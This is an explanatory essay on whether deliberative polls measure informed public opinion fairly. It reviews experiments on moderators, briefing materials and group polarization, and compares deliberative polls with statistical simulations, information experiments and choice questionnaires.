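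Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied moderators outside the classroom, in a national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe held in anticipation of oil money. The organisers drew the moderators at random from civil society leaders and public officials, and randomly assigned some of them to more than one group. According to Spada and Vreeland, who review the study, differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes, and opinion moved towards the moderators' own views.

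The researchers recorded the moderators' views a week after the discussions, so the groups might have influenced their moderators. Spada and Vreeland think this unlikely, because the moderators would have to be both very influential and very easily influenced. A more serious problem is that the moderators differed in more than their views. A moderator who favoured roads over clinics may also have been older, louder or better known, and the researchers can't tell from the data whether the moderator's view or one of these traits moved the group.

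Sandefur and colleagues designed their Tanzanian trial partly with this result in mind. They asked the moderators for their own opinions beforehand and assigned participants at random to 25 groups of about 15, reshuffling them halfway through the event. Participants whose moderator was more favourable to a policy did not end up significantly more favourable to it (the estimated effect was 0.023, with a standard error of 0.026). If moderators' and participants' opinions are both measured in standard deviations of citizens' opinion, as the paper's method implies, a moderator one standard deviation more in favour moved participants by at most about 0.07. The whole event moved opinion on gas exports by 0.27.

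They also checked whether the discussions sounded closer to the moderator's own view, using reports from independent note-takers and from the moderators. Neither set of reports showed this, and one of the two estimates is significantly negative, a result the paper doesn't discuss.

### Why the moderator experiments disagree

| | Yale | São Tomé | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators | Graduate students without authority | Civil society leaders and public officials | Trained facilitators |
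| What was random | Which option the moderator argued for | Which moderator led which group | Which participants each moderator got |
| Outcome | Secret vote after a 15-minute discussion | The groups' responses | Private phone interviews weeks later |
| Moderator effect | About 20 points towards the less popular option | Over a third of the variation | None detected |

The results most likely differ because the Yale moderators spoke up for an option and the Tanzanian ones were told never to express an opinion. If so, the two results don't conflict, because people respond to what a moderator says, and moderators with good training and supervision reveal little of their private views. An earlier American experiment fits this explanation. Spada and Vreeland report that it compared active moderators with passive ones, none of whom expressed a view, and found no robust difference in participants'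 opinions.

Status probably matters too. The moderators in São Tomé were people of some standing, and in a laboratory experiment that Spada and Vreeland cite, moderators were more persuasive when they seemed more expert. But the Yale moderators had no special standing and still had a large effect, so status can't be necessary.

People also gave their answers in different ways. The Tanzanians answered alone by phone, and nobody had asked their groups to agree. In São Tomé the outcome was the group's response, so members could have gone along with the moderator in public without changing their minds. Such conformity can't explain the result at Yale, where the ballot was secret.

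The Yale students had 15 minutes, no booklet and no experts, so three statements from a moderator were a large share of what they heard. The Tanzanians had seen the film and spent two days in discussions and expert sessions, which would reduce any one person's influence. Researchers also reached them weeks later, when a small effect might have worn off. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes.

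The Tanzanian trial is the closest match for deliberative polls, and its result is reassuring about individual moderators. It doesn't rule out a bias that the moderators share, because random assignment only reveals differences between them. If all 25 had been educated city people who were slightly sceptical of cash payments, and this had affected how they ran the discussions, every group would have moved in the same direction and the test would have missed it.

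### Nobody seems to have randomised the booklet

There is much less evidence on the effects of briefing materials and experts, because everyone at an event usually gets the same booklet and hears the same panels. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned participants in a deliberative poll to different briefing texts or sets of experts.

A few studies come close to testing this. In 2012 the American Institutes for Research randomly assigned people either to discuss the use of medical evidence in health care, using one of four methods, or only to read about it. According to *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015), 961 people took part in discussions and 377 were assigned to read, but the trial gave everyone background materials and varied only the format.

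*We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered* describes 36 workshops on the use of AI in public services that Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, ran between July and November 2025. Each lasted three and a half hours, and a randomly chosen half included a live Q&A with an independent expert. The paper reports that attitudes to AI shifted by about 0.39 points on a five-point scale with or without the expert. The expert may have added little because all 280 participants had watched nine short videos that already answered many of the questions people tend to ask. This suggests that an expert can be redundant when the videos are good, but the experiment covered only one expert on one topic and didn't test what people had learned. The result might differ with another expert or other videos.

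The most worrying hint of steering comes from an event without randomisation. Nesta's *What actually changes people's minds in a deliberation?* describes 72 people from across the UK who considered six ways to reform party funding. Each person divided ten points among the options at three stages.

| Stage | Share of points for more public funding of parties |
|---|---|
| After learning how the current system works | 13% |
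| After expert videos on the options and discussion | 14% |
| After learning how Ireland, South Australia and the USA do it | 22% |

Without a comparison group, some of the last jump could be a delayed effect of the discussion. Even so, opinion moved far more after a short segment on three countries than after the expert videos and small groups combined. Participants took the United States as a warning and South Australia, which bans private donations, as proof that public funding could work. Someone chose those three countries, and a presentation built around a country where public funding had gone badly might have moved opinion the other way and could have been just as accurate. Nesta recommends well-chosen foreign examples to break a deadlock. This is good advice for facilitators, but choosing examples that way makes informed opinion harder to measure.

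### The experiment that would answer the question

Two teams would each write a booklet independently, to the same brief and on the same proposals, and the same advisory board would vet both. Organisers would then randomly assign one booklet to half of the small groups and the other to the rest, keeping everything else the same, including the questionnaire and the pool of moderators. The difference between the two halves at the end would show how much the estimate depends on who wrote the briefing. Researchers could add a deliberately slanted booklet to find out whether discussion and opposing experts correct it, although nobody should do that in a consultation that a government will act on.

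How many people would this take? For a standard test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of $\delta$ standard deviations, at the 5 percent significance level, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

participants. Here $m$ is the size of the small groups, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between groups. The bracket is a penalty for giving whole groups the same booklet, since people who have spent a weekend talking to each other are not fully independent. With groups of 15 and a guess of 0.05 for $\rho$, the penalty is 1.7.

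| Difference to detect | Same difference on an evenly split yes/no question | Participants needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 standard deviations | 13.5 points | about 730 |
| 0.15 standard deviations | 7.5 points | about 2,400 |
| 0.10 standard deviations | 5 points | about 5,300 |

The first row shows the effect of the entire Tanzanian event on support for gas exports. A booklet with an effect that large would seriously undermine the method, yet detecting it reliably would take 730 people, more than the 526 who took part in Dallas. With 280 participants, Nesta could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more between workshops with and without an expert. If groups hardly differ, as the Tanzanian results suggest, the required sample sizes fall by about 40 percent.

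Detecting a difference of 7 or 8 points takes more participants than the usual weekend in a hotel can hold, but an online event could be large enough. The 2022 poll that Stanford ran with Meta had 6,342 participants, including those who only answered the surveys. Several polls could also each try two booklets and pool their results, which would also test more than one pair of authors.

Expert panels are harder to test, because hundreds of people listen to the same few speakers. An unusually persuasive economist would affect all of them at once, so researchers would have to base their sample size on the number of panels, not the number of people. With only two panels, one for each half of the participants, they couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the panels' balance or from how persuasive the speakers were. They would need perhaps ten or more panels for each half, with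 different speakers on each, and no organiser has yet run a deliberative poll that way.

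## Does group discussion itself distort judgment?

Even with a fair booklet and a neutral moderator, group discussion could lead participants away from the view they would reach on reflection. A group may move further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarization. Members may come to agree because disagreeing is uncomfortable. They may also move towards the opinions of men, graduates and the better-off, who tend to speak more confidently and be listened to more.

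None of these shifts is always a distortion. Someone who gives a lukewarm answer about a carbon tax because they have never thought about it might hold a strong view once informed, so a group of such people should end up further from the middle.

### Measuring the three distortions

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions*, score each distortion for one small group on one issue. They put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $\bar{A}_g$ and $\bar{D}_g$ be the average opinion in group $g$ before and after discussion, and let $s_A$ and $s_D$ be the standard deviations. Then

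$$\text{convergence} = s_A - s_D$$

$$\text{group polarization} = (\bar{D}_g - \bar{A}_g)\,S_g$$

$$\text{domination} = (\bar{D}_g - \bar{A}_g)\,R_g$$

$S_g$ is 1 if the group started above the midpoint of 0.5 and −1 if it started below. $R_g$ is 1 if the group's advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below.

Suppose a group's average support for a carbon tax rises from 0.6 to 0.7. The group already leaned in favour, so its polarization score is +0.1. If the men in the group averaged 0.5 at the start, the group moved away from them, and its score for domination by men is −0.1.

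Domination in this sense depends only on where opinions end up, so if two men talked all afternoon without persuading anybody, the score would be zero.

### Like-minded groups in Colorado

Sunstein (1999), an American legal scholar, argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* that discussion regularly moves groups towards a more extreme version of what their members already thought. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) tested this with 63 citizens of Colorado in *What Happened on Deliberation Day*. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group tried to agree on an answer.

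The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, so the two cities ended up further apart. Opinions within the groups also became more alike. A later account, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), reports that even the views people stated anonymously became more extreme and more uniform. People were therefore not just pretending to agree in front of their groups.

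The experiment is small, and because people in the same group influence one another, it provides much less independent evidence than 63 separate people would. It is still a serious reason to worry about discussion among people who already agree.

### The scores in 21 deliberative polls

Luskin and his co-authors calculated the scores for 21 deliberative polls held from about 1995 to about 2009 in Britain, the United States, Australia, China, Bulgaria and the European Union. The polls included about 400 small groups, most of which discussed several issues, for a total of 2,601 group-issue pairs.

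| Distortion | Average score | Share of pairs with a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | +0.013 | 59.5% |
| Group polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | +0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by the better off | 0.000 | 48.5% |
| Domination by people with all three advantages | −0.015 | 46.6% |

These averages are tiny. In a group of twenty, two people each moving a tenth of the scale towards the middle would produce slightly more convergence than this. Slightly more than half of the groups moved towards the midpoint. The scores are small even though participants changed their minds, moving by 0.2 on average, which is nearly one step on a five-point scale. The 1994 Manchester groups, which are part of this dataset, had already shown no consistent pattern.

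Even the slight convergence may have little to do with discussion, since opinions also converged in the control groups of the two Meta polls.

The evidence on domination is less clear. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other on average, and on gender, education and income the advantaged moved slightly further. Some of this convergence would happen without any discussion, because part of the initial gap between, say, seven men and eight women is noise in their first answers. On all three advantages combined, disadvantaged members moved 0.066 towards the advantaged, who moved only 0.031 towards them. If those figures cover everyone in each group, the average should have moved towards the advantaged by nearly 0.05, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that it moved away from them by 0.015.

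Luskin and colleagues treat scores near zero as a sign that participants were mostly weighing the merits. They reason that social pressure should produce all three distortions regularly, whereas good reasoning could move a group either way, depending on what was wrong with its opinions at the start. One-sided media and like-minded friends push people towards the extremes, while ignorance and inattention keep them near the middle. If these forces are about equally strong, reflection should undo each about half the time.

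High scores would be a good reason to distrust a discussion, but low scores don't show that the discussion was good. If each group followed its most confident member, and those members disagreed, the scores would still average about zero.

### Random tables at a budget forum

Random seating can show whether the make-up of a group matters. On 26 June 2010 the non-profit AmericaSpeaks gathered nearly 3,000 people in 19 American cities to discuss the federal budget deficit. These appear to be the forums that Dean Baker attacked. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) analysed answers from 2,793 people at 339 tables, usually of about ten. Organisers handed out shuffled table-number cards at the door, so some people were seated by chance at conservative tables and others at liberal ones. Each table had a trained moderator and balanced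 reading material. Participants rated six proposals, such as raising taxes on the rich or cutting defence, in the morning and again at the end of the day.

The researchers wanted to separate real changes of mind from random answering. They split each answer into three parts:

$$\text{answer} = \theta + \zeta + \varepsilon$$

$\theta$ is the person's general position from left to right, $\zeta$ is their view of the particular proposal beyond what that position predicts, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. They count as persuasion only those changes in $\theta$ and $\zeta$ that come from contact with the others at the table. A simplified version of their model for the first part is

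$$\text{shift in }\theta = \alpha H + \delta H^2 + \dots$$

where $H$ is the average starting position of the other people at the table, with higher numbers meaning more conservative. A positive $\alpha$ means that conservative tables pull everyone to the right and liberal tables pull everyone to the left. The researchers took $\delta$ as their test of polarization. If it were positive for conservatives, each extra conservative neighbour would push them right by more than the last one did.

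They found a large positive $\alpha$ and no sign of such an accelerating effect among conservatives or liberals, and concluded that the "law" of group polarization did not hold. The results were the same in an earlier AmericaSpeaks event on health care in California.

That conclusion is too strong if group polarization has its usual meaning, that a group moves further in the direction it already leaned. With a large $\alpha$ and no curve, a table of conservatives should still end up well to the right of a mixed table, which is roughly what happened in Colorado Springs. The test shows that like-minded company has no extra pull on people who already agree with it, but such company may still be harmful.

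People at the same table also changed their views of particular proposals in similar ways, even after the researchers controlled for ideology. This link was strong for cutting programmes, cutting defence, taxing the rich and a federal sales tax, and it was as strong for liberals as for conservatives. However, the tables also had different moderators, who could account for some of the shared change.

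Esterling and his co-authors rule out conformity because people filled in the final survey privately. That is a weak argument, since the Colorado groups also shifted in their anonymous answers. Esterling and his co-authors have somewhat better evidence that participants used reasons. People who found the discussion informative tended to move towards policies that their own side disliked, with liberals becoming more favorable to spending cuts and conservatives to taxes on the rich. But people who have just changed their minds may also be more inclined to call the discussion informative.

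### Initial majorities in Tanzania

Sandefur and colleagues used the Tanzanian trial, a full deliberative poll, to test whether people in randomly assigned groups of about 15 ended up more in favour of a policy when their group-mates had started out more in favour of it. Across the four topics discussed, the estimated effect of group-mates' initial support being one standard deviation higher ranged from −0.19 to +0.14, and no estimate was distinguishable from zero. The starting views of men, richer participants and more educated participants had no detectable effect either.

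The estimates are rough, with standard errors of about 0.2, so the true effect on cash payments could be as large as 0.57. But random assignment to groups limits the distortion, because the average view of 14 strangers doesn't vary much from group to group. Its standard deviation is only about 0.27 of an individual's. Even with an effect of 0.57, being in a group one standard deviation more favourable than usual would shift a participant by about 0.15 of an individual's standard deviation.

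The trial also shows why a positive domination score need not mean that anyone dominated. Richer Tanzanians were more opposed to cash payments before the event, and deliberation moved the whole group against the payments, with poorer participants apparently moving furthest, which would count as domination by the rich. But on gas exports, which richer people had supported less, deliberation moved opinion away from their view. Having richer group-mates who opposed cash payments also made no detectable difference, so participants may have turned against the payments for reasons unrelated to who was in their group.

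### Which features make the difference?

Deliberative polls differ from the Colorado experiment in several ways at once. Organisers mix people at random, ask for no joint verdict and discourage shows of hands. They also supply vetted materials, opposing experts and trained moderators. Luskin and colleagues think the first three matter most, but admit there is little systematic evidence on any single feature.

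Confidential answers can't be enough to prevent distortion, since the Colorado experiment used them. They stop people from reporting opinions they don't hold, but they don't stop one-sided pressure from changing what people actually think.

The case for random mixing is stronger. At AmericaSpeaks, a table's leanings moved its members, and a random table usually leans less than a table of allies. But a laboratory experiment points the other way. *Deliberation and Polarization*, a recent preprint, reports on 216 people who divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. They decided in like-minded or mixed groups, either unanimously or by taking the median proposal. Discussion moved every type of group, including the like-minded ones, towards a fairer split. In mixed groups, the selfish participants became much more generous, while the generous ones kept slightly more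 for themselves. The effect vanished when people went back to deciding alone.

In this experiment, therefore, people behaved differently around others without changing their minds, whereas in Colorado the change carried over to private answers. The topics may explain part of the difference. Keeping money from refugees in front of other people is embarrassing, and the norm of fairness pushes everyone in the same direction, but no such shared norm exists for affirmative action.

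Asking for a verdict probably encourages agreement, but neither the money experiment nor the AmericaSpeaks study isolates this effect. The money experiment compared two decision rules and had no condition in which groups only talked, and the AmericaSpeaks tables were asked to prioritise options together.

Sunstein (2000) accepted that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize and attributed this to their materials, which set out competing claims of fact and value. Esterling and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Grönlund, Herne and Setälä on groups of like-minded people as evidence that deliberative rules can prevent polarization. Deliberative polls as a whole therefore seem to prevent systematic polarization, and some of their features may do so even in like-minded groups. But nobody has tested the features one at a time, so anyone who copies only some of them can't assume that the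 safeguards still work.

### How far the verdict depends on the company

Groups that discuss the same question under the same conditions provide a measure of this error. If the company made no difference, the groups' final averages would still differ by chance, because different people sit in each. Any further spread comes from what happened in the groups. For groups of $m$ people,

$$\text{variance of group averages} = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m} + \sigma_u^2$$

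where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of opinion within groups and $\sigma_u^2$ is the extra variance due to the group. The share $\rho$ used earlier to calculate sample sizes is $\sigma_u^2/(\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_w^2)$.

If $\rho$ is 0.05, as guessed earlier, the group's influence has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05}$, or 0.22 of the standard deviation of opinion. On an evenly split yes/no question, a person's chance of saying yes would then vary between groups with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. In a poll with 20 groups, most of this variation cancels out, leaving an error of about 2.5 points in the overall average. Group assignment therefore affects one person's informed verdict, $D_i$, much more than the public's.

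In Tanzania, the groups' final answers did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This is encouraging, but by a rough calculation, a test with 25 groups of 15 would miss a true $\rho$ of 0.05 about one time in three. At the AmericaSpeaks event, people at the same table did change their opinions in similar ways, so the group had some influence.

Comparing groups can't reveal a bias that they all share. If 70 percent of the public favours a policy, about 95 percent of random groups of 15 will start with a majority in favour. If discussion strengthens majorities, nearly all the groups will then move the same way. Their averages would stay close together, but the poll would overstate informed support. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it reproduces the public's majority in almost every group. The 21 polls offer some reassurance, since their groups moved slightly towards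 the midpoint on average. Organisers could test for the bias directly by seating some groups with equal numbers from each side and comparing their verdicts with those of the random groups.

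## Do other ways of estimating informed opinion give the same answer?

Researchers can look for a bias that all the small groups share by using methods that have no groups. These include statistical simulations, information experiments, and choice questionnaires, which build the briefing into the interview. None of them involves a moderator or a confident group member, so if they give the same result as the poll, that result is less likely to be an effect of the group setting.

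### How a simulation works

The prediction that a statistical simulation gives is called simulated informed opinion. Analysts usually produce it in four steps.

1. They take a survey that covers opinions, personal traits and factual knowledge, and give each respondent $i$ a knowledge score $K_i$ from 0 to 1.
2. They fit a model of opinion:

$$\Pr(i \text{ supports the policy}) = F(\alpha + \beta K_i + \gamma X_i + \delta K_i X_i)$$

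Here $X_i$ stands for traits such as age, education and income, and $F$ converts the sum into a probability. The last term, called an interaction, lets the effect of knowledge vary with these traits.

3. They set $K_i$ to 1 for everybody, leave the traits alone and calculate each person's new probability of support.
4. They average these predictions over the population.

Take an invented country where half the adults are graduates and a survey asks about a carbon tax.

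| | Share who are informed | Support among uninformed | Support among informed | Actual support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-graduates | 20% | 40% | 50% | 42% |
| Graduates | 80% | 60% | 70% | 68% |

Actual support in the whole country is 55 percent. Among informed people it is 66 percent, but four in five of them are graduates, who are more likely to support the tax anyway. The simulation keeps graduates and non-graduates at half the population each and makes everyone informed. Support is then 70 percent among graduates and 50 percent among non-graduates, which averages to 60 percent. The simulation therefore attributes 5 points of the 11-point gap between informed people and the whole country to knowledge, and the other 6 to differences in who is informed.

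Commentators often report opinion among informed people without adjusting for who those people are, as in two British examples. Prospect's *Before and after* describes the debate about university tuition fees, in which three in ten people supported the government's scheme. Support was much higher, a large majority, among those who knew that there were no up-front fees, that loans carried very low interest and that poor students would not miss out. But these facts are the scheme's selling points, so its supporters may have been more likely to learn them. Opposition to a proposed assembly for the north-east of England, by contrast, was always strongest among those who claimed to be well informed. Support for the assembly fell from 59 percent in February 2003 to 29 percent in October 2004, and to 22 percent in the vote that November.

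### What simulations have found

The political scientist Larry Bartels applied the method to the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. Survey interviewers had rated each respondent's knowledge on a five-point scale, and Bartels predicted how each voter would have chosen if they had voted like similar people with the top rating. On average, a voter's probability of backing a candidate differed from the informed prediction by about 10 percentage points. Many of these individual differences cancelled out, but sitting presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have done with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost 2 points better.

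Bartels later wrote in *The Irrational Electorate*, in The Wilson Quarterly, that actual votes fell about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips. He contrasted this with Richard Lau and David Redlawsk's finding that about 70 percent of voters chose the candidate who best matched their own preferences. The two results are compatible because Lau and Redlawsk took each voter's party loyalty and policy positions as given, whereas Bartels asked what would happen if knowledge altered them.

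Simulations of other votes have produced similar results, which *Why information matters in politics*, an online guide to the statistics, summarises.

| Votes simulated | What changed with better-informed voters |
|---|---|
| Six Canadian elections | Probably the outcome of one |
| Six Swedish elections | Probably the outcome of two |
| Three European Parliament elections | Some parties' support, by 10 points or more |
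| Two Danish elections | The balance within each bloc of parties; in one case, doubling voters' knowledge would almost have doubled Conservative support |
| Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union | Remain went from a minority to a majority |

Policy opinions matter more for a comparison with deliberative polls. The political scientist Scott Althaus simulated how a well-informed public would have answered policy questions in the American national election surveys of 1988 and 1992. The recorded opinions sometimes differed considerably from the simulated ones, because knowledge was low on average and unevenly spread between social groups. The actual public looked more progressive than the simulated one on some issues and more conservative on others. On economic questions, the simulated public was more favourable to markets and less keen on government services.

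Estimates of informed opinion can depend on whether the model lets the effect of information vary between groups. Bartels also studied the tax cut that President George W. Bush signed in 2001, which two-thirds of people with an opinion supported, and argued that Americans would have been more opposed if they had been better informed. In a reanalysis of the same survey that let the effect of information vary with ideology and party, support rose with information among Republicans and conservatives. Better information might therefore have divided the country further on the issue, which a single average effect would have hidden.

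### What counts as informed?

In a simulation, "fully informed" means having the top score on whatever measure of knowledge the survey includes. Bartels used interviewers' impressions of how informed respondents were. Such impressions are fairly reliable, with an estimated score of 0.78 on a scale where 1 means no measurement error, compared with 0.89 for a 27-question quiz.

The online guide's worked example uses a question about immigration that 34,366 people answered in a British panel survey, and it measures knowledge with four factual questions. The method counts the top tenth of scorers as informed, but 46 percent of respondents got all four right, so nearly half the sample counted as informed. A simulation of a fully informed Britain based on this scale would therefore estimate what people would think if everyone could answer four fairly easy questions.

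The survey questions may also test the wrong kind of knowledge. Most ask about general political facts, such as which party controls the legislature, and a person can know those without knowing whether crime is rising. In 2001 the political scientist Martin Gilens showed that facts about a particular policy affect people's views of it in ways that general knowledge scores don't capture. A simulation based on those scores can therefore miss much of the change in opinion that a briefing booklet would produce.

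Simulated opinion also depends on what knowledgeable people think at the time. One American analysis, which the guide cites, found that the effect of information on party preference and on views of immigration, gun laws and same-sex adoption shrank between 2004 and 2016. The analysis attributes this to the United States entering a "post-truth era" in which facts matter less to opinion. But informed Americans may instead have become more partisan, making their views a worse indication of what uninformed people would think if they knew more. The simulation can't distinguish between these explanations.

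### Informed people may differ in other ways

The main objection to this approach is that whatever led people to become well informed may also have shaped their opinions, since they chose to follow politics or grew up in families that did, rather than being assigned to be well informed.

In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens develop this point against proposals to give more political power to knowledgeable citizens. They compare knowledge to statins, which lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins can still have a higher risk than people who don't, because a high risk is why they take them. In the same way, knowledge could improve everyone's judgment even if the people who have it judge worse than average. They imagine a society of committed partisans who collect facts to win arguments, and apathetic citizens who would respond to the facts with an open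 mind but have no reason to look for them. The best-informed people there would mostly be partisans.

A simulation is less exposed to this than a simple comparison, because it holds measured traits fixed. It can't do this for traits that the survey didn't measure, or measured badly, such as the urge to win arguments. Let $\bar{M}$ be simulated support and $\bar{A}$ actual support. Then

$$\bar{M} - \bar{A} = \sum_g w_g\,(1 - k_g)\,(\tau_g + b_g)$$

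where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population and $k_g$ the share of its members who are informed. The real effect that information would have on the group's uninformed members is $\tau_g$. The hidden difference, $b_g$, is how far apart the group's informed and uninformed members would have been even with equal knowledge.

In the invented country, $\tau_g + b_g$ is 10 points in both groups, but the survey can't show how much of that is the hidden difference. If the hidden difference is zero, informed support is 60 percent. If it accounts for all 10 points, information has no effect on support, and informed support is 55 percent. If informed people would have been 10 points less keen on the tax than uninformed people without their knowledge, information adds 20 points and informed support is 65 percent.

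Robert Erikson, a political scientist who specialises in public opinion, was not persuaded by Althaus's results, according to a post on Econlib, an economics website. An obvious suspicion is that hidden differences between informed and uninformed people affect the results on economic policy. Informed people tend to be richer, and a survey's income bracket is a crude guide to someone's wealth, job security or expectations, any of which could make them like markets more.

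### The fight over party loyalty

Bartels held fixed age, sex, race, education, income, occupation, religion, region and a few other traits. He left out party loyalty and ideology because they might result from information. If learning about politics turns someone into a Republican, holding their party fixed removes part of the effect he wanted to measure. But if they were a Republican first and began following politics because of it, leaving party out attributes some of the effect of party to knowledge. A single survey can't show which came first, and probably both happen.

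The choice of statistical method matters a great deal. In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, Sekhon reanalysed Bartels's data and found that the information effects vanished once the model included party, ideology and their interactions. They also vanished in Bartels's own model when Sekhon used a technique that gives less weight to voters whose choices the model predicts badly.

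Sekhon then tried to avoid the problem with surveys that interviewed the same people more than once. He matched people whose knowledge changed during a campaign with people whose knowledge didn't but who had given similar answers in the first interview, including on party and previous vote. In the United States, the two groups' voting intentions differed in September, but by election day the difference was no longer detectable. In Mexico's 2000 election, the difference persisted. Sekhon's explanation is that in established democracies, parties, polls and interest groups give inattentive voters enough cues to vote as attentive ones do.

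This is a better design, but it answers a narrower question. It picks up what people learn in a few weeks, and much of the measured change in knowledge must be error. Suppose that people's true knowledge at the two interviews correlates at 0.9. With a reliability of 0.78, the measured scores would correlate at about 0.70, and the share of the variation in measured change that is real would be

$$\frac{0.78 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} \approx 0.26$$

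Error on that scale makes real effects look smaller. It can't be the whole explanation, since Sekhon did detect effects in September. His results also concern votes, and voters who know little else can rely largely on a party label. A question about revenue sharing or gas exports has no such label, so knowledge could matter far more to how people answer it.

Sekhon doubts that anyone can say who would win if the entire electorate were well informed, because parties, journalists and advertisers would behave differently. He thinks data can only show what would happen if one voter, or a few, knew more. The same limit applies to a deliberative poll, whose participants learn about an issue while the politicians and media around them behave as before.

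### Giving people facts at random

An information experiment removes the hidden difference between people who have the facts and people who don't, because chance decides who gets them. In part of Gilens's study, randomly chosen respondents learned, for example, that the crime rate had been falling or that foreign aid took up a very small part of the federal budget, while others answered the same policy questions without the facts. Learning the facts changed people's judgments.

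The facts had the largest effect on people who knew the most about politics in general, probably because a new fact is easier to use if you already know how it fits in. Simulations use these people's opinions to estimate what everyone else would think if informed, which assumes that these people are fully informed themselves. That assumption is wrong if one sentence about the crime rate changes their minds.

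An experiment gives a clean estimate of the effect of the particular facts it supplies, but learning those facts rarely makes someone well informed. The choice of facts can tilt the result, as it can with a briefing booklet. Experiments also usually supply little information, so a null result, like that of the half-hour film in Tanzania, may only mean that participants were given too little.

Chatbots could give people more information and tailor it to them, since people can ask about whatever they don't understand. In randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared conversations with AI models about political issues with internet searches. The two were about equally effective at increasing people's belief in true statements and reducing their belief in false ones, across different issues, models and prompts. The team's survey of the British public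 also found that 13 percent of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 general election.

These trials suggest that chatbots could be a cheap way to run an information-only arm. But the trials measured what people believed to be true, and a gain in knowledge doesn't show what someone would conclude about a policy. A chatbot also writes a different briefing for every participant, so no advisory group can vet the text in advance. If it persuades people as well as informing them, both the persuasion and the information would change their opinions.

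### The choice questionnaire

Dutch researchers, including Willem Saris and Peter Neijens, developed the choice questionnaire in the 1980s to find out what the public thought about ways of generating electricity. They worried that people would answer a question about nuclear power without knowing what the alternatives involved, so they included that information in the interview.

The questionnaire describes a policy problem and a short list of options. For each option, respondents read what consequences experts expect, decide whether each one is an advantage or a disadvantage, and rate how much it matters to them. They can then compare the totals and choose. Suppose someone gives one option +6 for cleaner air and −4 for higher bills, a total of +2, and the other option totals −1. The first option scores 3 points higher, but the person can still choose the second.

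This method has some advantages over a weekend deliberative poll. Respondents can do it at home, so the sample can be large and fewer people will refuse because of the time it takes. Everyone gets the same material, and nobody has to speak in public. The ratings also record respondents' reasons, so researchers can check whether people's choices fit their own judgments of the consequences.

But that record is less useful than it appears, because someone who has just added up a score may feel obliged to follow it. The format also works better for decisions that people can break down into consequences, such as a choice between power stations, than for questions like capital punishment, where many people object to the act itself regardless of its consequences. Respondents also can't challenge the experts' list or hear from somebody whose job depends on the answer, as they could in a small group.

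### Do the methods agree?

*Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) provides the most direct comparison. It applied the simulation and the deliberative poll to the same respondents, so differences between samples can't explain any difference in the results. The two methods gave broadly similar estimates across a range of major policy areas. With both, political awareness strongly affected individuals' opinions. Most of these effects cancelled out in the totals, so the overall shifts were modest, but collective opinion changed substantially on a significant minority of issues. Sturgis concluded that the similarity lends some support to both approaches.

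Similar results from a deliberative poll and a simulation of informed opinion provide more support when they come from questions where opinion shifts substantially. When neither method moves opinion much, the two will agree almost automatically. Suppose they match exactly on 16 of 20 questions, but on the other four the simulation shows a rise of 10 points and the poll a fall of 10. The average gap would be only 4 points, although the methods contradict each other on every question where information makes a difference. A good test would check whether large shifts go in the same direction. Deliberative polls also usually have only a few hundred participants, a small sample for a model with many traits and interactions, and wide margins of error make it easier for two estimates to look alike.

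Agreement is most informative when the methods would go wrong for different reasons.

| Possible source of error | Simulation | Information experiment | Choice questionnaire | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden differences between informed and uninformed people | Yes | No | No | No |
| Organisers' choice of facts or experts | Only through the quiz | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moderators and other participants | No | No | No | Yes |
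| Wording of the opinion question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistakes common among experts and the educated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a simulation and a deliberative poll both show support for a carbon tax rising by 10 points. If the poll's rise came from pressure in the small groups and the simulation's came from unmeasured differences between informed and uninformed people, two unrelated errors would have to match in size and direction. That could happen once, but it becomes very unlikely if the methods agree on many questions where opinion moves in different directions.

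Agreement between the methods doesn't help with the problems in the last two rows. If economists overrate the benefits of free trade, participants will hear this from the expert panel, and well-informed survey respondents will already have read it in the newspapers. Both methods would then overstate informed support for trade, and their results would agree. Both would also go wrong in the same way if the questionnaire left out the option most people would prefer.

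Disagreement is harder to interpret. If a poll moves opinion and a simulation doesn't, discussion may have taught people something no quiz measures, or it may have pressured them. If the simulation moves opinion and the poll doesn't, informed people may have already differed from uninformed people in ways other than knowledge, or the poll's weekend may have been too short. An information-only arm drawn from the same sample would help, since it avoids both the hidden differences and the discussion. If its results matched the simulation's, the poll's small groups would be the first thing to examine.

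Even if the averages match closely, the methods may disagree about individuals. Because most individual effects cancel out, a simulation and a poll could both estimate informed support at 60 percent but disagree about which people make up that 60 percent. If both use the same respondents, a researcher can check this by comparing each participant's simulated probability of support with their answer after deliberating.

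## How close does this come to the idealized judgment of philosophers?

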